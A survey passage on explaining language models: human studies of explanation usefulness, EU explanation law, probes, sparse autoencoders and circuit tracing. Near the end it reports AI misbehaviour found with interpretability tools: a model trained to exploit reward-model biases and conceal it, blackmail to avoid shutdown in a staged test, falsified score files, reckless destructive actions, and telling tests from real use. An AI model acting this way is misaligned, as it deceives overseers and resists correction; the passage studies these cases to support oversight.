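Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021), in *ILDC for CJPE*, collected about 35,000 cases from the Supreme Court of India and removed the final decision from each text. Five legal experts read 56 of the cases, predicted the outcomes and marked the sentences that justified their predictions. The experts were right 94% of the time, while the best model was right on 78% of its test cases. To explain the model, the researchers used a form of deletion, hiding parts of a document and measuring how far the predicted probability fell. The sentences that most affected the model's predictions differed considerably from those the experts had marked.

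Such a mismatch could come from the model or from the explanation. Another problem is that a court writes its judgment after reaching a decision, so even the account of the facts may hint at the result. A lawyer with a pending case has no such text, so the model's accuracy and the explanations may not carry over to pending cases.

### Finance: judging a borrower

When a small business applies for a loan, a loan officer often writes an assessment, which a credit expert reads alongside the financial data before deciding whether to lend. The expert can use SHAP scores to see what raised or lowered the estimated risk. An applicant who is refused may want to know what to change, and for that they need a counterfactual instead.

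Stevenson, Mues and Bravo (2021), in *The Value of Text for Small Business Default Prediction*, trained a BERT model on 60,000 of these written assessments. The text alone predicted defaults surprisingly well, but adding it to the financial data did not improve the predictions. The study did not test whether explanations helped the credit experts. Highlighted words can show why the text received a high risk score, but not whether the text added information to the financial data.

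Explanations in finance can also help people game the model. Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Practice*, point out that if a model values companies from their reports, companies may write their reports to influence it. A published list of phrases that raise the valuation would make this easier.

### Moderation: deciding whether a post breaks the rules

Moderators read posts that users or models have flagged and decide whether to remove them. They have many posts to get through, so an explanation has to save more time than it takes to read.

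Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2021) gathered about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab for *HateXplain*. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and marked the words behind their decision. The models that classified the posts best did not necessarily have the most plausible or faithful word scores. The annotators were crowdworkers, who may not apply a platform's rules as its moderators would.

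*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on professional moderators. Generic explanations had no effect on their speed, and the moderators often ignored them. Structured explanations, which linked parts of the post to elements of the policy such as the target of the abuse, reduced the time per decision by 7.4%. We can infer little from this speedup about whether moderators would notice a wrong explanation.

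### Can people predict the model better?

If an explanation teaches people how a model works, they should be able to predict its output for other texts. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students who had taken computer science or statistics courses. In one version of the test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. In the other version, they predicted the model's output after the input was edited.

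The model got half the cases wrong, so the students couldn't succeed just by giving the right answer. They also had to answer every question. This removed an advantage that anchors had in the earlier study by Ribeiro and colleagues, where students could skip cases that a rule didn't cover.

Without explanations, the students were right 62.7% of the time for film reviews and 70.7% for records of people's income. The table shows how explanations changed this, in percentage points:

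| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| The most similar known example | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Step-by-step edits that change the label | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 |

LIME's gain on income records was statistically significant, and so was the gain from similar examples in the test with edited inputs when Hase and Bansal combined both kinds of data. These were the only two significant results among twenty comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance. The study was too small to show that the explanations were useless for text, and the 95% interval for LIME on film reviews runs from about −9 to +11 points. But everyone saw the explanations in the second round, after some practice, which should have made gains more likely.

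LIME may have helped the students with tables of records and not with film reviews because the same few columns recur in every record. A student who learns that education matters can apply this to the next person, but the words change from review to review. The experiment wasn't designed to test this. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't show which ones helped them predict the effect of an edit.

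Self-explanations can also raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a related question. When the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

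The gain amounts to 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. It also depended on how the related question was written. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when the question included extra facts, but fell from 56% to 54% when GPT-3.5 had written it.

The volunteers' comments help explain this. Volunteers did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail that didn't determine the answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

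Language models that took the same kind of test gained far more from the explanations, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. The models' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time. Large simulatability gains measured with models as observers are therefore weak evidence that people would benefit.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

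Most users want to know when to follow a model, not how to predict its output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An explanation is useful if it reduces one without increasing the other. An explanation that only makes people more willing to agree with the model improves their results when the model is usually right, but doesn't help them spot its mistakes.

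Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) ran a careful test of this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Each crowdworker judged 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The assisted groups all saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations were words highlighted by LIME or phrases chosen by a person for the reviews, and short arguments written by a person for the admission test. Each group had about 100 people.

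On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights for the recommended label reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, even when a person had written them.

The averages combine two opposite effects. For beer reviews and the admission test, explanations for the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In both cases, they made people more likely to agree with the model. For book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. The researchers suggest that the model's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less.

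They also tried showing arguments for both labels when the model was unsure. This made people less likely to follow doubtful advice, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy, because they still had to find the right answer themselves. Some participants reported that highlights let them read reviews faster. Together with the result for moderators, this suggests that saving time is a more realistic goal for highlights than improving decisions.

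Explanations may be more useful when people can easily check them against evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowdworkers to assess a model's verdicts on eight claims, four of which the model had judged wrongly. For each claim, they could use the verdict or choose to do more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict with one click. One group saw the reasons for the verdict, another saw the reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a confidence percentage.

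| Explanation | Used correct verdicts (%) | Used wrong verdicts (%) | Opened all the documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 35.5 | 83 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1 | 39.5 | 57 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4 | 32.1 | 55 |

The differences in how people used the verdicts were not statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that the explanations helped or harmed. But people who were given an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence. They seem to have treated the explanation as a summary of it.

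Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have access to evidence. Their result is consistent with this, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that the evidence made the difference. The documents also appeared next to the verdict, whereas in earlier studies that linked to outside sources, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time.

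According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in an experiment that explanations can increase people's reliance on a language model's answers, while sources help them reject wrong ones. Both explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

The evidence from doctors is more limited and doesn't concern text. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, 19 intensive-care physicians made prescribing decisions in a simulation before and after they saw a model's recommendation. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. The time they spent looking at the explanations did not correlate with how useful they said the explanations were. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding explanations to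 a recommendation did not significantly change clinicians' trust, satisfaction or understanding.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check.

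The Court held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The customer must be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the computation is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must disclose the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

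This requires an explanation that is both faithful and understandable, and the Court's suggestion is a counterfactual. For a simple scoring rule, it is easy to supply. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, give the example of a clinic that sends a patient with chest pain straight to a heart specialist if

$$s = 1.0\,(\text{abnormal ECG}) + 1.0\,(\text{raised troponin}) + 0.5\,(\text{over 65}) - 1.0\,(\text{clear other cause}) \ge 2$$

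Each term in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false. A patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG scores 1.5. If the blood test then shows raised troponin, the score becomes 2.5 and the patient qualifies. Anyone can work out what would have changed the decision. The researchers contrast this with an invented dialogue in which a chatbot answers the same question with "it depends on the overall picture".

An organisation that uses a language model can change one item of data, run the model again and report what happened. This answers the Court's question directly if the data consist of separate items such as income and past debts. It is harder with a letter or a loan officer's assessment, where there are countless possible edits and each may change several things at once. Models did poorly in tests by Mayne, Kearns and colleagues when asked what would have changed their answers, so asking the model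 is not a safe substitute. Word scores alone don't meet the demand either, because they don't show what different data would have done.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision, even when a human takes part in it. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. It doesn't include systems that moderate posts, but the EU's Digital Services Act separately requires platforms to give users reasons for removing their content.

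The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the main requirements for listed systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the same classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

Explaining the model is only part of what Article 86 requires. If a bank employee reads a model's risk score and refuses a loan, the bank must also explain how the employee used the score and what else affected the decision. No attribution method can recover this from the model, so the bank has to record it when the employee decides.

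## Reading a model from the inside: probes, features and circuits

If a film-review classifier changes its label when "7/10" becomes "4/10", its activations must carry the rating in some form. Edits and word scores don't show how the activations represent the rating or which parts of the network use it. Model-level explanations are based on the activations themselves, so producing them requires access to the model's internals.

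### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a property of a text from a larger model's activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, describe the usual procedure. The researcher runs the model on texts with known labels, records the activation vector $x$ of the last token at one layer, and fits a logistic regression:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

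Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the model's parameters. The vector $w$ is a direction in the activations, and $p$ rises as $x$ moves along it. If the probe labels new texts correctly, the property can be read from the activations at that layer. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 probing tasks, such as recognising whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page.

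A probe with enough parameters can succeed by memorising which label goes with each word, which reveals little about the model. A control task measures how well the probe can do this. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, so that "plot" is always 1 and "acting" always 0, for example, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, the language model should not encode them, so any success comes from the probe memorising the words. Suppose a probe recognises nouns with 95% accuracy. If it also reaches 92% on the control task, the 95% is weak evidence about the model. If it reaches only 60%, the activations must make nouns easy to recognise.

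Control tasks don't answer the more serious objection that a model can encode a property without using it. To test for use, one removes the property and watches the output. The simplest removal subtracts the part of the vector that lies along the probe's direction:

$$x'=x-\frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

For $w=(3,4)$ and $x=(2,1)$, the fraction is 10/25, so $x'$ is $(0.8,-0.6)$ and $w\cdot x'$ is 0. The probe now gives the same result for every text. If the model's labels change when it continues its computation from $x'$, the model was using something along the direction of $w$.

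If removing a direction changes the model's labels, the model may still not be using the property, because the same direction may carry other information too. Comparing the effect with that of removing random directions partly guards against this mistake. If the labels don't change, the model may be using a different direction that also encodes the property. Researchers therefore train a new probe on the altered vectors and repeat the removal until no probe can detect the property. INLP, one of the methods tested on the restaurant reviews, works this way.

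### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought to look for. Most neurons (single numbers inside the network) respond to several unrelated things, so we can't list the concepts a model represents by going through its neurons one by one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give superposition as the likely reason. A model that represents more concepts than it has neurons has to spread each concept over many of them.

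A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few internal features, which are directions that each respond to a recognisable property of the text. The idea is that a large collection of texts involves a huge number of concepts, but any one text involves only a few. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

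$$z=\text{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\bigr),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $z$ has one entry for the strength of each feature and is usually much longer than $x$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ of feature $i$, so the reconstruction $\hat x$ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training minimises

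$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. The second term also makes the remaining strengths too small. Suppose a single feature is active, with a true strength of 3 and a direction of length 1. For an estimated strength $z$, the loss is $(3-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is lowest at $z=3-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.4$, the autoencoder estimates the strength as 2.8.

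Gao and colleagues avoided this by keeping only the $k$ largest strengths, setting the rest to zero, and training on the reconstruction error alone. In 2024 they trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. A practical obstacle at this size is that features can die during training, meaning they stop responding to any input. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features died in some experiments, but only 7% did in the largest autoencoder.

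To find out how much the features miss, researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power. By an older measure, the same autoencoder preserved 98.2% of performance. That measure defines 0% as the performance with all the activations set to zero, which damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

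### Naming a feature and testing the name

Training produces features without labels, and there are too many for people to inspect. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the usual solution in *Position*. A language model receives some texts in which a feature is strong and some in which it is weak, and labels the feature with what the strong ones have in common. To check the label, researchers have a language model mark which other texts contain that concept, then measure how well the marks agree with the feature's actual strength.

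Labels tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well under an earlier method because it covered every case where the feature was active, even though it also covered many where the feature was inactive. This problem gets worse as features become more specific.

Switching a feature on or off tests the label in another way. To set feature $i$ to a chosen strength $c$, one changes the activations to

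$$x'=x+(c-z_i)\,d_i$$

and lets the model continue. This leaves the other features alone, along with whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If a feature really stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, raising it should produce text about the bridge, and Anthropic once made a chatbot in this way that worked the bridge into every answer. Setting $c$ to zero is the better test of whether a feature contributed to a particular output. A very high $c$ can push the activations far outside their normal range, so it shows only that the direction is able to produce the behaviour.

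### What the dictionary leaves out

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 autoencoders, on a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. However many features one adds, the curve doesn't fall below

$$e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}$$

With $k=32$ active features this is about 0.20, and with 128 it is about 0.18. If the curve holds beyond the sizes they tested, almost a fifth of the variation in the activations would remain unexplained.

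Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They split the error into a part that a fixed linear formula can predict from the activations and a part that it can't:

$$x-\hat x=Bx+n$$

Here $B$ is a fitted matrix and $n$ is the remainder. The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. This regularity suggests that the autoencoder misses whole groups of directions, some of which a larger one could learn.

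The leftover part $n$ is more troublesome. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size as the autoencoders grew, provided the number of active features was fixed. New autoencoders trained on $n$ alone reconstructed it poorly and found features that were harder to interpret. Yet $n$ affected the model's predictions in proportion to its size. So if someone searches the features and finds nothing about an applicant's gender, that is weak evidence that the model ignores gender.

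The features also depend on how the autoencoder is trained. Two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values learn different features, and a broad feature in a small autoencoder can split into several narrow ones in a larger one. It is therefore unclear whether the features belong to the language model or to the autoencoder.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a stable set of features underlies a model's activations. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of such features, then under certain conditions an autoencoder of limited size will recover the most common features, and larger autoencoders will recover those and more. Their intuition is that separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient than one word for "tree beside a pavement", because with the combined word, describing a lone tree takes an extra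 word for the missing pavement.

The tests used two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors but don't generate text. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with 4,000 features had matches in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,000 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. Some broad features that disappeared at medium sizes returned at larger ones, as the theory predicts. The features were considerably more stable than earlier work suggested, but many still lacked matches, so a label based on a single autoencoder needs checking against a second.

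### Looking for something known

If features correspond to concepts, they should make good probes, especially when there are few examples to learn from. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1. For each of the 113 tasks, they trained a probe on only the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression, that worked directly on the activations.

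The researchers chose among probes using separate validation data, because picking the best one after seeing the test results would have favoured whichever approach had more versions. They then tested whether adding feature-based probes to the options improved the final result. With plenty of data, adding them made the average result slightly worse. When examples were scarce or one class was rare, it brought no meaningful average improvement. When some training labels were wrong, feature-based probes did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

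Probes were also tested on texts unlike their training examples. One, for instance, was trained to recognise the phrase "living room" in English and then tested on other languages. Logistic regression generally did better on such texts than probes built from features. The eight features in the "living room" probe included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the results slightly.

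Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a second large evaluation with similar results, in which Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts. Logistic regression, and even just asking a language model, detected the concepts better than a sparse autoencoder did. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better for making a model write about a chosen concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

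Autoencoder features did poorly on detection because they are computed from the activations, so they can't contain more information about the text than the activations do. The imperfect reconstruction suggests that they contain less, while a probe trained directly on the activations has access to all the information there.

### Looking for something unknown

Peng, Movva and colleagues accept these results but argue that both evaluations tested the wrong use of sparse autoencoders. In each, the researchers named a concept first and then looked for it. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows which concept to name, because it produces a long list of candidates, and researchers can then check which ones predict an outcome.

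Movva and colleagues did this in 2025 with news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* that a feature labelled "mentions being surprised or shocked" was associated with higher engagement with headlines, and one for food safety with lower restaurant ratings. Movva also co-wrote the position paper, so this example isn't independent support for its argument. The findings describe patterns in the data, like the link between negation and contradiction in MNLI, rather than what a model relies on.

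Dugan and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, used features to build a detector of AI-written text that people can inspect. Universities and publishers use such detectors to make decisions about individuals, but the most accurate ones give no reasons. The researchers started with Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and adapted existing autoencoders at four of its layers. A language model labelled each feature from 10 documents, then predicted from the label alone how strong the feature was in 50 documents. The researchers kept only features for which the rank correlation between predicted and actual strength was at least 0.7. They then trained a logistic regression on the maximum strength of each remaining feature in a document. To explain a result, the detector lists the features that contributed most, with their labels.

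The table shows each detector's AUC in per cent, the chance that it ranks a random AI-written text above a random human-written one. All the detectors were trained on the same collection, and the last two columns show results on texts from other sources.

| Detector | Similar texts | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 930 features of style and grammar | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Gemma 2 fine-tuned as a detector | 99.8 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
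| Labelled features of the fine-tuned detector | 99.2 | 82.4 | 92.0 |
| Labelled features of Gemma 2 before fine-tuning | 96.9 | 95.3 | 94.5 |

The last detector did best on unfamiliar texts. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, it caught 89.2% of AI-written texts in the COLING test, while the fine-tuned model caught 53.2%. For this task, using a detector whose reasons can be read meant losing some accuracy on familiar texts but none on unfamiliar ones.

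But the best detector in the table replaces the opaque one rather than explaining it. Someone who wants to know why an existing detector flagged an essay needs the surrogate in the third row. The surrogate is nearly as accurate as the original on familiar texts, but the two could disagree about a particular essay or agree for different reasons. The labels are approximate too, and the detector is only partly transparent, like a concept bottleneck model.

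### From features to circuits

A list of active features doesn't explain how those features lead to an answer. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as the smallest part of a model's computation that performs a particular task. They note that existing search methods assume the same parts matter at every position in a text. An attention head that matters only at the "7" in "7/10" would violate this assumption.

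Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, trace circuits between features. They first build a replacement model, in which sparse features take over the work of the small network in each layer. If $x^{\ell}$ is the vector entering layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ is what that layer's small network adds to it, the replacement computes

$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\bigr),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

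JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. A feature reads from one layer but can write to all later ones, which shortens the chains people have to follow. The attention heads are unchanged.

The replacement is far from perfect. For an 18-layer test model, the largest version predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. These were fairly hard cases, in which the original predicted the right token but gave it a probability below 80%.

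To study one prompt, the researchers add back the replacement's errors as fixed numbers, and also fix the attention weights and the scaling in the normalisation layers. The outputs now match exactly, although this is true by construction and doesn't show that the original model works the same way. The benefit is that features now affect one another linearly. If source feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and the weight from $s$ to a later feature $t$ is $w_{s\to t}$, the arrow between them has the value

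$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

and the input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming arrows. Suppose a feature for Texas has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.6 towards a feature that promotes the word "Austin", and a feature for capitals has a strength of 1.5 and a weight of 0.4. Their arrows are 1.2 and 0.6, and together they supply an input of 1.8.

The result is an attribution graph whose nodes are internal features, unlike the graphs that trace influence between the sentences of a prompt and an answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Removing the least influential parts cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and the researchers sort them by hand into groups with similar meanings.

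### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first or used a learned, direct association between Dallas and Austin.

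In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the replacement model, so to check it the researchers changed the original model's activations. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

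The swap is the most convincing of these results because it produced a specific new answer, as predicted. The agreement between features is less informative because the experimental procedure guarantees some of it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's output.

This case is one of the successes, but Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. One reason is that the method takes the attention weights as given. It can follow information from one word to another but can't explain why the model moved it there. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model abbreviated "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" seemed to have minimal influence, and they suspect it acted mainly through attention.

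Graphs can still reveal influences that a self-explanation would leave out. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models and to avoid mentioning this. A feature related to these biases was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one of the same 100 questions without the dialogue format. After listing some law schools, the model recommended calling the emergency number 9-1-1 in 42% of samples and voting in 56%. Suppressing the bias features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

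The result was less clear in a third example, where the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient. Most of the support for "chocolate" came from ordinary cooking features, but suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". The researchers knew which biases the model had been trained to have, which must have made the relevant features easier to recognise than in a model with an unknown goal.

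Other researchers can trace feature circuits with *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), an open library that its developers tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### What Anthropic read in its 2026 models

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced a different method, the Jacobian lens. For every word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Applying the lens to a text gives a list of words for each layer. For a question about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the list included "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

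As with probes, the word might only reflect a computation that happens elsewhere. Anthropic tested this by swapping patterns. Replacing "spider" with "ant" made Claude answer 6 instead of 8, and replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to the right ones for China.

In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So a model can use the same information, at least in the form the lens detects, in one task but not in another.

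These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the most active ones throughout a text, multi-step reasoning almost disappeared, but Claude classified sentiment about as well as before. The lens is therefore a poor tool for explaining why the model gave a film review a particular label.

Anthropic also uses the lens to look for misbehaviour. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, it threatened blackmail in some runs. Its original good behaviour may have depended partly on signs that the scenario was artificial.

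During a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model edited a file of scores instead of improving the system that the scores measured. The word "manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model typed the false values. Anthropic takes such words as evidence of the model's intentions. This evidence is weaker than in the blackmail case, where the researchers changed the patterns and the behaviour changed too. A pattern for "manipulation" might appear whenever a text involves falsified data, even if the model didn't falsify it.

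System cards for new models now include readings of this kind. One Anthropic card lists large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning among its analyses. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its activations indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive. Outsiders can't check this directly because the model's weights are closed.

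Anthropic also continues to work on sparse autoencoders. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include preliminary work on a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that awareness of being tested had so far affected the model's behaviour only modestly.

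## What size, architecture and access rule out

People often attribute four different obstacles to "scale". A method may need too many runs, the architecture may lack something the method relies on, a complete explanation may be too long for anyone to read, or researchers may not have access to the model's activations. Faster computers help only with the number of runs. Anthropic can read the activations of its own models, but outsiders can't, however much computing power they have.

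### What each architecture allows

*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods by the three families of transformer. It lists LIME, SHAP and most probing under encoder-only models, chain-of-thought prompting and circuits under decoder-only models, and written self-explanations under encoder-decoder models. Some of this sorting reflects real differences between the architectures, but much of it reflects which models researchers happened to test. LIME, for example, needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on all three families, and today's decoder-only models readily write self-explanations.

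In an encoder-only model such as BERT, each token can draw on the words before and after it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict hidden words, so masked words are a normal input for it. Perturbed masking, one of the methods in the survey, uses this. It masks one word and records the vector at that position, then masks a second word too and measures how far the vector moves. Repeating this for every pair gives a map of which words depend on which, without training a probe. An encoder-only model can't write a chain of thought or a self-explanation, because it doesn't generate text.

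A classifier built on a decoder-only model computes a vector at each position that depends only on the text up to that point. Progressive inference, which Palikhe and colleagues also describe, makes a prediction from each vector and credits each word with the change it brings. If the score is 0 before the first word of "not bad", −1 after "not" and +1 after "bad", the words get −1 and +2 from a single run. The Shapley value averages the credits over both orders in which the two words can be added, and this run gives the credits for one of them. However, a prediction made partway through a text may differ from what the classifier would return if the text ended there.

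When a model generates text, its earlier words can hide the influence of the prompt, as its reasoning steps can. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, describes a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict that an adjective comes next, but "black" determines which one. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a model's short answers to 120 questions. The model's earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, the question received 25%, and most of the rest went to tokens that mark the format of the conversation. A reader of these scores might wrongly conclude that the question hardly mattered. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed.

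Researchers can also experiment on decoder-only models by changing the worked examples in the prompt. Palikhe and colleagues describe a study by Wei and colleagues, who reversed the labels of all the examples. Smaller models mostly kept to what they had learned in pretraining, while larger ones could follow the reversed labels. An explanation of a small model may therefore not hold for a larger one of the same design.

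Encoder-decoder models have attention weights that run directly from each output word to the input words. In models that turn a list of facts into a sentence, Juraska and Walker found that these weights track the fact just mentioned in the lowest layers and the fact about to be mentioned in higher layers. These patterns help detect facts the model left out, but they are unreliable for detecting facts it repeated. Decoder-only models have no separate weights for this, because the same attention covers both the prompt and the answer.

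### Models that use only some of their parameters

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. In each layer, a router chooses a few small networks, the experts, for each token and adds up their outputs:

$$y=\sum_{j\in\text{chosen}} g_j\,u_j$$

Here $u_j$ is the output of expert $j$ and $g_j$ is the weight the router gives it. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight of them per token.

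Gradients don't capture the router's abrupt switches between experts. Suppose integrated gradients moves from a blank input at $\alpha=0$ to the real one at $\alpha=1$. The router picks an expert that outputs $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is below 0.5, and one that outputs $\alpha+1$ when it is above 0.5. The output rises from 0 to 2, but its slope is 1 on both sides of the jump, so the scores add up to 1 instead of 2.

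Nguyen measured this gap on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small mixture-of-experts model. The scores missed the correct total by a median of 47% with 200 steps and 121% with 50 steps. Keeping the experts that the router had chosen for the real input reduced these errors to 17% and 37%. But scores computed with fixed experts leave out any influence a word had on which experts the router chose.

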